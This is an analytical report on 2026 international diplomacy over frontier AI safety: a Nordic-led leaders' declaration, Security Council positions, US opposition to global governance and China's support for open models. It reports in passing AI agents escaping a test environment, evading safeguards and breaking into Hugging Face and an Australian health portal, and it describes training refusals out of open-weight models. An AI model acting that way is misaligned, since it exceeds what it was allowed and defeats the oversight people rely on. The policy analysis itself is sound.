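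The Paris Call also gave companies a larger role than Barrot had given them in New York, where he urged states to write the rules. In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the same text under another title, the signatories agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. France may still regard such pledges as preparation for UN rules. Governments often agree on a political text before negotiating a treaty. But seven weeks after the briefing, France had obtained only a promise from the leading American developers.

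### The declaration of 21 September

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A call for control of frontier AI models" on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed it at the launch. The 22 include Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and both Stubb and Finland's prime minister.

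The two had gathered support partly through personal messages. Støre said that when he texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland. It describes the leaders behind this push as a Western club, though the signatories also included Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

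The leaders began from recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real systems without permission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the full text, with three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
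- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

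The leaders asked for independent evaluators to have "sufficient access" to AI models but did not say what that would include. Evaluators who can only type questions into a finished product see only the answers that pass the company's filters. With an unfiltered version and records of the model's actions, they may find dangerous abilities that the filters hide.

They also asked for the tests to take place before deployment, so the request would cover cases like the July breach only if "deployment" includes a company's own use of a model.

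**Incident reporting.** Albanese, one of the signatories, disclosed the June intrusion into an Australian government website two days after signing. With a shared reporting system, other governments might have heard of it during the summer and checked their own websites for the same weakness. Governments would first need to agree on what counts as "serious", and Bengio's proposed common definition of an AI incident could settle that.

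**The institution.** A capability threshold is a level of ability that governments choose in advance as a signal for action. They might choose, for example, the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Experts would need a common test for this ability, and someone would have to run it on each new model and report the result before the institution could call states together. The leaders did not say what states should do once they met.

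Zeff and colleagues compare the leaders' efforts to the nuclear arms treaties of the early atomic age. An AI institution could also follow a looser model. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board coordinates financial regulation among major economies, but its standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, have a legal basis for entering nuclear sites. The declaration's wording allows either kind of body.

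### Whether the signatories asked for binding rules

Some news reports gave the declaration more legal force than its text supports. AFP, the French news agency, wrote that leaders had urged "binding safety measures" in a report published by The Jakarta Post as *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The declaration does not contain the word "binding", and the closest word is "mandatory", which describes testing models before deployment.

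The word "mandatory" appears in the request to companies, which leaves unclear who would impose the tests. A company can make a test mandatory for its own engineers, and a parliament can make it mandatory for companies, but neither step creates an obligation between states. The leaders proposed no treaty, and a government that promises to "explore" an institution can keep its promise by studying the idea and rejecting it.

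In the statement that accompanied the launch, Stubb went a little further and encouraged UN members to act so that the world would have institutions able to set standards, follow their verification and convene states, according to the Finnish presidency. Støre said that development of the most advanced models had to proceed at a pace that let people keep control of it. This was close to Barrot's principle but came nearer to saying that developers might have to slow down. The other leaders had not signed either remark.

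The declaration therefore clearly supports common standards but leaves their legal form undecided. It gives the Security Council no role. The leaders addressed their request for an institution to all UN member states.

### Which Council members signed

Three of the Council's fifteen members were on the President of the Republic of Finland's list at the launch. Foreign Minister Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani signed for Bahrain, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen for Denmark and President Edgars Rinkēvičs for Latvia. The list does not include Britain, France, Greece, China, Russia, the United States, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama or Somalia.

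Von der Leyen signed as head of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, but EU governments keep their own foreign policies, so her signature can't be taken as the position of France or Greece. Leaders of Denmark, Latvia and six other EU countries signed separately.

The declaration remained open to other leaders. The Dutch government published it on 22 September, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the number of countries at 21, one more than the Finns had counted the day before. Britain and France were still absent, as were the United States, China, Japan and India. Greece was absent on 21 September, but its status after that is unconfirmed.

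France's absence from the declaration is surprising, since Macron had been discussing AI regulation with Carney, and Barrot's speech overlapped with it on rules, oversight and the UN. France may have disagreed with the substance. Another possible explanation is that France and Britain each had their own plans. France was about to chair the Council meeting. Britain hoped to mediate between the United States and China, neither of which had signed, so it had some reason to avoid joining one group before the talks began.

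The signatures also give a rough measure of support in the Council, where a resolution needs nine votes. If Britain, France and Greece voted with the three signatories, a resolution would have six. It would still need votes from three of the other six elected members, and no veto from the United States, China or Russia. Denmark and Greece will have left the Council by 2027.

Among G20 members, Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye support the declaration, as does the European Commission. Their governments have already endorsed independent evaluation and shared incident reporting, which Britain wants to include in its proposed standards.

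### What the elected members asked for

Coverage of the 23 September briefing gives detailed remarks from only one elected member, Pakistan. No text of a statement turned up for the other nine. Reporters wrote mostly about the company heads and the permanent members. 尚 and 谭 report what all five permanent members said and mention none of the elected ones. Even Pakistan's The News International, in *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), introduced the meeting with the American rejection of international controls and China's call for shared governance.

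The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Somalia may have delivered a joint statement rather than three separate speeches, as the Council's African members often do. The declaration reliably shows what the leaders of Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia had endorsed two days earlier, though their representatives may have made other requests in the chamber.

Earlier speeches cannot show how these members responded to the September 2026 briefing. Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia were already on the Council during the three-hour debate recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), but that debate took place ten months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and governments may have changed their views since the debate.

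| Elected member | Signed by 21 September 2026? | Requests on record |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Yes | Common standards, mandatory testing, incident reporting, study of a new institution |
| Colombia | No | No text of a September statement found |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | No | No text of a September statement found |
| Denmark | Yes | Same requests as Bahrain, through the declaration |
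| Greece | No | No text of a September statement found |
| Latvia | Yes | Same requests as Bahrain, through the declaration |
| Liberia | No | No text of a September statement found |
| Pakistan | No | Human control, limits on military AI, fairer access, international cooperation |
| Panama | No | No text of a September statement found |
| Somalia | No | No text of a September statement found |

None of these entries justifies labelling a government's position on frontier AI "binding". The strongest wording from any elected member is the "mandatory pre-deployment testing" that Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia endorsed. This was a small step for Denmark and Latvia, because EU law, which also applies in Greece and France, already requires developers to evaluate frontier models. That law covers American and Chinese developers only when they offer their models in the European market. Common standards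 could extend similar tests elsewhere. Bahrain is outside the EU, so its signature is better evidence of support beyond Europe.

### Pakistan: human control and fear of exclusion

Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, reaffirmed his country's commitment to international cooperation on AI at the briefing, according to Radio Pakistan's *DPM reaffirms Pakistan’s commitment to international cooperation on AI* (2026). He wanted AI to remain under human control and warned of misinformation and cyber-attacks. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reported that he also warned against technological exclusion.

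Poorer countries can be excluded from AI if their companies and universities cannot afford advanced models or if a foreign government restricts sales. Safety rules could reduce access further if they confined powerful models to a few approved users. Poorer countries can also be excluded if their officials lack the staff and computers to test a system before a hospital or ministry uses it. Help with testing would ease that shortage without spreading dangerous models more widely.

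The declaration recognised both problems but offered a concrete remedy only for the second. Its signatories wanted to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and asked for every region to have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". With that access, a government such as Liberia's could rely on a sound test of a foreign model without building its own institute. Kenya and South Africa signed, but the three African members of the Council did not.

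Dar welcomed the UN's first Global Dialogue and supported a China-led initiative for cooperation on AI, Geo News reported. Pakistan is not a member of the G20, so it has a practical reason to prefer a forum where it can comment on proposed standards in its own name. But the Dialogue cannot make rules, so Dar's welcome is not evidence that Pakistan wanted binding ones.

Dar linked inequality to military competition. He said AI must not become "another facet of ongoing arms race", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026). A country that fears falling behind its rivals has a reason to deploy AI weapons before testing them well, which gives its rivals the same reason to hurry.

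Pakistan's envoy returned to the subject on 24 November, when the Council discussed how AI and drones are changing war. Global Issues reported that Guterres told members "killer robots must have no place in our future". The Pakistani envoy said that decisions about nuclear weapons must remain strictly under human control and called for curbs on the arms race, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). The envoy also described today's wars as proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting, in which software helps to choose whom or what to attack.

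Pakistan has nuclear weapons, so a rule on nuclear decisions would limit its own forces as well as those of its rivals. The presidents of two permanent members, Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China, had already affirmed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political and gave neither side a way to check the other's command systems.

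### A weapons treaty would not regulate frontier AI

Three elected members, Pakistan, Colombia and Panama, have supported binding rules on autonomous weapons ("killer robots"), which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2013 Pakistan became the first country to call for a ban on them. In 2023 Colombia and Panama joined other Latin American and Caribbean states in the Belén Communiqué, which called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument. These positions do not show that the three governments support binding rules on AI in general.

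Such a treaty would place duties on states and their armed forces. It might ban weapons that a commander cannot predict or control, or require a person to approve certain attacks. The software in such a weapon can be fairly simple, since a drone can recognise the shape of a tank and dive at it without a frontier model.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, were general-purpose models that a company was testing. No army had deployed them, and they controlled no weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have required OpenAI to strengthen its test environment, admit independent evaluators or report the breach.

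Rules for civilian AI can leave military uses uncovered. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is legally binding on the states that ratify it, but it excludes national defence. The EU's AI law also exempts systems that serve only military purposes. Governments that want binding limits on the dangers of both civilian and military AI would have to negotiate one broader agreement or two separate ones. Pakistan reportedly made requests about AI in weapons and nuclear decisions, while Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia endorsed tests for the companies that build frontier models.

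## The United States and its case against global governance of AI

The United States told the Council that governments should not create new global structures to control AI, while Britain, France and several elected members wanted common rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that AI was advancing quickly but said this was no reason to slow it down. At home, the administration was already supervising American developers more closely. Six days after the meeting, President Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments.

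### Kratsios's argument

Kratsios told the Council that concern about controlling AI did not justify halting work on it or building new worldwide structures to restrain it, Borenstein and Peltz report. He then told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the benefits. *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT, adds that he said his government was taking steps to make AI development safe and responsible and was committed to diplomacy and dialogue.

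But according to the Center on International Cooperation, he warned that this dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", whether in the Security Council or in other forums. The G20 is one such forum, so the warning also applied to the plan Miliband had just announced.

Kratsios argued against a pause shortly after Amodei published an essay, on 12 September, asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and give independent evaluators complete access. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk supported the proposal. Trump replied in the General Assembly on 22 September that he would not "stifle growth" of AI, which he said would be bigger than the industrial revolution.

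The case against waiting is that delay can also harm people. If an international approval process holds back for two years a model that would help to find a drug, some patients will die who might have lived. Kratsios had made a related point in February at an AI summit in New Delhi, saying that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). But large benefits do not show that the risks are small, and a country that slows down for a year still gets most of the benefits later.

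Jurisdiction gives the American position more support. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the summer's incidents, are American companies. The United States could use its own laws to order them to change their practices, while an international body would first have to negotiate its powers with governments including China's and Russia's.

The fear of "drift" is also understandable. Governments might agree on a definition of an AI incident, then set up a shared reporting system, then hire staff to run it, and later ask the same staff to judge whether a model is safe. The 21 September declaration had already raised the idea of a new institution.

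The United States could block a text in the Council or the G20, and a treaty would bind it only if it joined. But an American veto in the Council would not stop other countries from agreeing on standards among themselves and writing them into their own laws, which American companies would have to follow to sell in those countries.

### What the United States refused and what it accepted

The administration's statements and actions during 2026 show that the American position was more selective than a rejection of international controls, which is how news reports often summarised it.

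| Proposal | American position |
|---|---|
| A new global structure to govern AI | Refused |
| A pause in development | Refused |
| International dialogue | Accepted, if it does not lead to global governance |
| Coordination with allies on particular security threats | Open to it |
| Joint work on methods for testing models | Takes part through its national institute |
| National safety measures | Accepted |
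| Negotiated global safety standards | Opposed in June 2026 |

Three months earlier, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had said at an Atlantic Council event that the United States was talking with allies about coordinating responses to certain national security threats. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the administration saw "potential benefits" in such work but opposed developing AI frameworks with international governing bodies.

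An allied government could therefore expect the United States to consider a request for help against an AI-assisted cyber-attack, but the United States would probably refuse a request for a common safety standard that every developer had to meet.

Technical cooperation falls between these two requests. The American institute belongs to the network that produced July's guide to good testing practice. The guide helps institutes measure models in similar ways but doesn't tell governments which results are acceptable. Britain's standards would go further if they set a minimum level of safety, and American technical staff might then have to stop cooperating.

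### How the position changed between 2024 and 2026

Under President Biden, the United States had promoted UN work on AI. It sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in March 2024, and Antony Blinken chaired the Council's AI meeting that December. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy permanent representative, James Kariuki, thanked the United States for its "international leadership" in AI governance.

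Kratsios reversed this policy in the Council on 24 September 2025. He said that the United States "totally" rejected all efforts by international organisations to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that the American delegation also criticised the UN's role. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* notes with approval that the speech lasted less than five minutes, and presents it as a notice that the UN would not dictate American policy.

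A month earlier, the General Assembly had created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without opposition from any member, including the United States. But the United States later resisted these bodies too, and in February 2026 it voted against appointing the Scientific Panel's members.

Kratsios rejected global governance in much the same way in 2025 and 2026, but he treated the danger of AI differently. In 2025 he called existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. He listed it alongside social equity and climate "catastrophism". In the reported parts of his 2026 speech, he acknowledged that AI capabilities were growing rapidly, described American safety measures and said that concern about control did not justify a pause.

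The July breach is a likely reason for the change in Kratsios's speech. He would have struggled to tell the Council that loss of control was only a fixation after OpenAI's models had attacked another American company. But Roytburg reports that after Amodei's essay, Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" on social media and wrote that AI needed no safeguard except a "high IQ" president. The change in the speech is therefore weak evidence of what the president believed.

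The 2026 argument that national governments should deal with the risk is harder to refute with evidence of danger than the 2025 claim that the risk was imaginary. Another escaped agent would not refute it, because critics now have to show that national measures would fail.

### The offer to share American technology

Kratsios's invitation to allies was part of a trade policy the administration had pursued for more than a year. According to CSIS, a July 2025 executive order on AI exports set the goal of having other countries adopt American technologies, standards and governance models. Two months later, Kratsios told the Council that the United States would help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure. A partner government might, for example, run its own public services on American chips and models.

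If enough countries did this, their purchases would spread American technical standards without a negotiation in the UN or the G20. In that sense the United States does want international standards, but it objects to writing them jointly with a rival AI power or with governments that do not build AI.

The administration offered help to countries that could not afford the technology. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced financing through the World Bank and two American agencies, and a Tech Corps of volunteer experts, modelled on the Peace Corps, to help governments use AI in public services. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* also records that India signed the declaration of Pax Silica there, joining an American-led partnership to secure supplies of AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals.

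At the partnership's second summit, in Washington on 25 June, Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. He said that governments should approach AI mainly through "the lens of opportunity" and should not try to build every part of the technology themselves, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He called the alternative "innovation sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. This partly answers Pakistan's fear of exclusion, since a poorer country could take part without its own chip industry. But that country would depend on American suppliers and on the American government, which decides what they may export.

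In August, American officials drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the Pax Silica and AI opportunity texts that they could not also join China's AI framework, according to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026). Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) also reported that the United States planned to make its partners choose sides.

The 35 signatures complicate the claim in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) that the administration and its allies were isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules. Many countries wanted American technology enough to sign American texts, but they did not necessarily share the American view of safety rules. Australia and Singapore belong to Pax Silica and also signed the declaration of 21 September. Britain, also a member of Pax Silica, proposed the standards that Kratsios opposed.

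### The June order and the September Accord

In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, so developers would not legally need permission to release a model.

Events that month made the arrangement look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that developers now face a licensing system in practice.

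A formal licensing law would normally specify what evidence a company must provide, how long the decision will take and how to appeal. Companies had much less information about the Trump administration's AI testing framework. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

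Trump and the companies signed the Accord on 29 September. The "Super Intelligence" in its name is the administration's term for AI in general, not just for machines far more capable than people. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged. Kratsios had already used the word in the Council, where the United States described itself as the leader in "frontier superintelligence", according to The News International.

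The White House added deadlines on 3 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to meet them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor.
- By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due.

An internal control is a procedure a company uses to keep its work within set limits. For example, an AI developer might require someone outside the product team to approve an agent's internet access during a test. An auditor could check the company's records to see whether it had followed the rule. Such an audit might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment before July.

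The deadlines are awkward because the auditors are to be in place a month before the minimum standards they would presumably check against. The companies will also hire their own auditors. Companies hire their financial auditors too, but those auditors face legal penalties if they approve false accounts. A company could break a voluntary promise under the Accord with no penalty except embarrassment, unless the government used some other power against it.

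### National control and voluntary promises

The Accord is consistent with what Kratsios told the Council, since he objected to a pause and to new global structures, and it contains neither. American companies made promises to an American president, and the White House set the dates. The June order is also a national measure.

It fits less well with Trump's own words. Gold reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" only days before he signed the Accord. But his administration asked six companies for safety teams and auditors, which suggests it thought AI needed some safeguards.

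The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June is harder to reconcile with the Council statement. The government did not pause Anthropic's research, so Kratsios could still say that he opposed a halt to development. But it used legal force to stop customers from using finished models. Roytburg reports that Trump later claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and singled out Amodei. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it rarely uses.

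The administration's preference for national measures is therefore much clearer than its preference for voluntary ones. It asks companies for promises, but it has also been willing to coerce a company to get a particular result. This approach gives the president more freedom than a detailed law or an international standard would, since either would limit the government as well as the developers.

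The Accord is mildly encouraging for Britain. American companies have agreed to outside auditing, which resembles Burnham's principle of independent checks, so they could hardly call the idea unworkable at the G20. The administration could accept similar practices abroad while still refusing to let a group of governments write them. The G20 summit in Miami was an opportunity for it to show how far it would go.

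### Risks that cross borders

Bengio raised the main objection to the American position at the meeting. He told the Council that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone", Reuters reports. He had made a similar argument to the Council in 2025. According to the United Nations transcript of that debate, he said the problem extended beyond any one nation's borders, and that countries that do not trust each other would need technical means to verify their agreements.

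The Australian case shows a gap in national supervision. Australia's government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had broken into its health portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Even if American officials had tested the model for 30 days before its release, the June framework, as described publicly, would not have required anyone to warn Australia. Australia could pass its own reporting law, but it would struggle to investigate a company whose computers and staff are in the United States.

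American measures also do little about foreign developers. No Chinese company takes part in the Accord, so audits in California would not stop a terrorist group from using a Chinese open-weight model to make a weapon.

The Liberian representative, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said that the Council could not wait for a total collapse before organising collective defences, The News International reports. He also warned against regulating AI too much, so he was not endorsing every proposal that Kratsios rejected.

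The administration argues that countries can cooperate on a specific danger without a global authority. It would work with allies on the threats Helberg described, and it dealt directly with China, its main rival. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between them on AI incidents. Nextgov reports that the White House also hoped to shape international norms by keeping its technological lead.

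This is a reasonable answer for urgent warnings, because two governments can open a secure line faster than 193 can agree on one, and they may share secrets that they would not give to a large organisation. It works less well for countries outside the arrangement. Liberia could suffer an attack by an American or Chinese model, yet it has no leading AI company to regulate and little to offer Washington in exchange for information. The influence that the United States gains from technological leadership is also limited mainly to countries that choose American products.

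Some arrangements fall between a purely national system and the centralised control that Kratsios described. In the 2025 debate, Guterres cited aviation safety as a case where governments had agreed on rules and built institutions for a dangerous technology. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, adopts common standards, but national authorities certify aircraft and supervise airlines. American regulators, for example, still approve Boeing's aircraft. The agency grew out of a conference that the United States hosted in Chicago in 1944.

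AI is a harder case than aviation because engineers know far more about why aircraft fail than about why an AI agent fails to follow its instructions. A standard written now could require the wrong test for years. That is a good reason to keep early standards few and easy to revise, but it does not explain why the United States should reject common standards that its own regulators would enforce.

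## China's support for global governance and open models

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, asked governments to give AI development and security equal weight and to agree on a global framework for governing AI, with the UN as the main channel. Kratsios warned against this kind of worldwide arrangement. Fu also encouraged open-source development and objected to countries that make others take sides. He is not reported to have asked for binding rules. China and the United States still agreed within three days to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

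### What Fu Cong asked for

Fu called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He wanted developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice in decisions about AI. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, had a similar concern about exclusion.

Development and security are hard to weigh equally when they conflict, and Fu did not say which should take priority. For example, a company might have a model that could help doctors in countries with few specialists, but be unable to show that the model will stay within its limits. Altman's condition would have stopped the company before it built the model, and Barrot's principle would hold the model back until people could control it.

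On safety, he asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with risks that arise within AI systems and from their use. He also said governments should stop terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups from misusing AI. On military AI, he urged caution to avoid misjudgements and an arms race, opposed attacks on civilians, and said that people must always make the final decision.

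In Xinhua's account, this demand for human decisions concerns weapons. Fu did not elaborate on the risks that arise within AI systems, but they would presumably include a civilian agent escaping from a test. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping was more direct during his visit to Washington that week, saying the technology must develop under human control.

Fu was sharper about countries that make others take sides. He defended each country's right to choose AI technology, products and services according to its needs and the market. He said exclusive "small circles" slow technical progress, harm smaller countries and split technical standards, so that systems no longer work together. According to a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, republished by National Business Daily as *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026), he also accused such groups of helping particular powers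 to monopolise technology and seek "digital hegemony".

Fu named no country in these reports. The United States was probably his main target, given the letter its officials had drafted in August.

Fu's concern about split standards supports Altman's request for common ones. China blocks ChatGPT, and under Fu's principle that countries have a right to choose, another government could likewise keep Chinese models out of its hospitals or ministries. He objected to one government pressing another to make that choice.

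### Which body would lead, and whether its rules would bind

Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. He had already promised on 31 July that China would consult other countries through the UN on major questions about AI governance, according to China Daily's *China: UN a solid platform for AI cooperation* (2026). In another Council debate on 24 November, he asked for the UN to play the same role for technology in general, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

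"The UN" could mean the General Assembly, with its Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, or a new agency. Fu made these requests in the Security Council twice that autumn, but he did not ask the Council itself to lead in either reported speech. China could veto any Council resolution but has only one of the 193 votes in the General Assembly. Developing countries hold a large majority there, which suits China because it wants them to have more say.

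On the framework, Fu asked governments to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and to reach a broad consensus soon. Either a treaty or voluntary standards that each country copied into its own law could achieve this. Xinhua's summary of the September speech includes no legal duty, penalty or right of inspection.

This vagueness may be deliberate. In *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) found that China's statements on AI at the UN in 2024 and 2025 emphasized broad principles and that their central feature was "normative ambiguity". Broad principles are easy to support because governments with very different laws can each claim to follow them. But other governments cannot tell from them whether China would let foreign evaluators into DeepSeek or Moonshot.

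In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Council that countries urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). Fu was still asking for one a year later, after the July breach. A framework that depends on broad consensus will be slow or weak as long as the United States rejects global governance, although China could win most other countries' support for a text without the United States.

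China has binding AI rules at home. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of that assessment concerns political and other prohibited content, so it is not a test for loss of control. Chinese authorities addressed a wider range of dangers in version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, released on 14 September 2026. Zhang (2026) reported in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that the new version updates the classification of AI risks and recommends technical and administrative responses. China therefore already has rules and guidance it could bring to a negotiation on standards, and its reluctance to mention binding rules in New York does not come from a general dislike of regulation.

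### China's own AI organisation

Fu also promoted the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which he called the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI. China had proposed it in July 2025. A year later, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that developing and governing AI should be a global effort, and criticised the "overstretching" of national security, according to *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026).

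Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam were among the countries that signed the agreement to establish WAICO on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). None of the five has a leading frontier AI developer or its own seat in the G20. They have good reason to join a body that might offer technology and training, but their signatures are little evidence of whether WAICO could restrain the companies that build the most capable models.

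An agreement of this kind usually commits its members to a budget and voting procedures. Members would need further rules to require tests or incident reports from one another. In July, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed openness, solidarity, and "security and controllability" among China's principles for AI governance, and invited all countries to join.

WAICO could support the UN by training officials and helping poorer countries use AI. It could also compete with the UN if it issued its own standards, because governments would have two sets to choose from. China would have more influence over an organisation it proposed and hosts than over the General Assembly. WAICO's open invitation makes it different from the exclusive groups Fu criticised, but countries that want American technology may still feel they have to choose between that technology and WAICO.

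### Why open models complicate testing before release

Fu encouraged "open source", a term people often use loosely for AI. Strictly, an open-source model comes with its code and enough information about its training for others to study and rebuild it. Developers of open-weight models may publish only the trained parameters, called weights, which let others run the model and train it further.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and users send requests to it there, so the developer can filter the answers, keep records, suspend an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, users can copy the weights to their own machines. The developer then cannot see what they do with the model, make them install a correction or delete their copies.

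This independence is much of the appeal for countries that fear exclusion. When the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, customers lost access until July. No government could have taken away an open-weight model so easily. With suitable computers, a university in Togo could keep using its copy after a trade dispute, adapt it to local languages and avoid sending patients' records abroad. Delangue told the Council that open tools would spread control as well as capabilities, Xinhua reported. Chinese companies benefit too, since their open-weight models can win users in countries that do not want to depend on American suppliers.

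But the same independence makes mistakes harder to correct. Before a release, testers can only check for dangers they have thought of. If customers later discover that a closed model helps with an attack on a power grid, its developer can block those requests or take the model offline. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep using the old one.

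Testers would also have to consider how people might modify the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away. In 2023, Palisade Research did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Testing only whether the released model refuses to help would therefore miss much of the danger. Testers would need to remove the refusals themselves and then measure what the model can do. Even those results could become outdated, because users can later make the model more capable by connecting it to better tools.

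A common standard could allow for this by requiring stronger evidence of safety before a developer publishes weights than before it offers the same model as an online service. It could also require a staged release, in which the developer first runs the model on its own computers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights months later if no serious problem appears. Either rule would delay access and require governments to agree on how much danger is too much. One lenient government could make the others' rules ineffective, since people anywhere can download weights published in one country.

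Openness can also improve safety. Independent evaluators can examine an open-weight model without the company's permission, repeat each other's experiments and study the model's internal workings. Defenders benefit too, as Hugging Face did from a Chinese model in July. These advantages make a strong case for publishing models that testers find to be well short of dangerous. The case is much weaker for a model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, because giving defenders the same model doesn't cure the people an attacker infects.

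China's requests therefore conflict for the most capable models. Fu wanted governments to keep AI from terrorists, but a developer cannot exclude terrorists from a public download. His reported remarks do not include a threshold above which developers should keep weights private, or a test to pass before release. On the day of the meeting, Zhang, citing Reuters, had expected DeepSeek and Moonshot to brief the Council. If they had, they might have explained how they make such decisions.

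### China and the declaration of 21 September

China did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish declaration, and Xinhua's summary of Fu's speech does not mention it. The explanations below are therefore inferences from China's other statements and the timing.

China may have objected to how a group of mostly Western leaders drafted the text. In December 2024, Fu told the Council that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). This explanation fits China's record best, although the signatories also included Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa.

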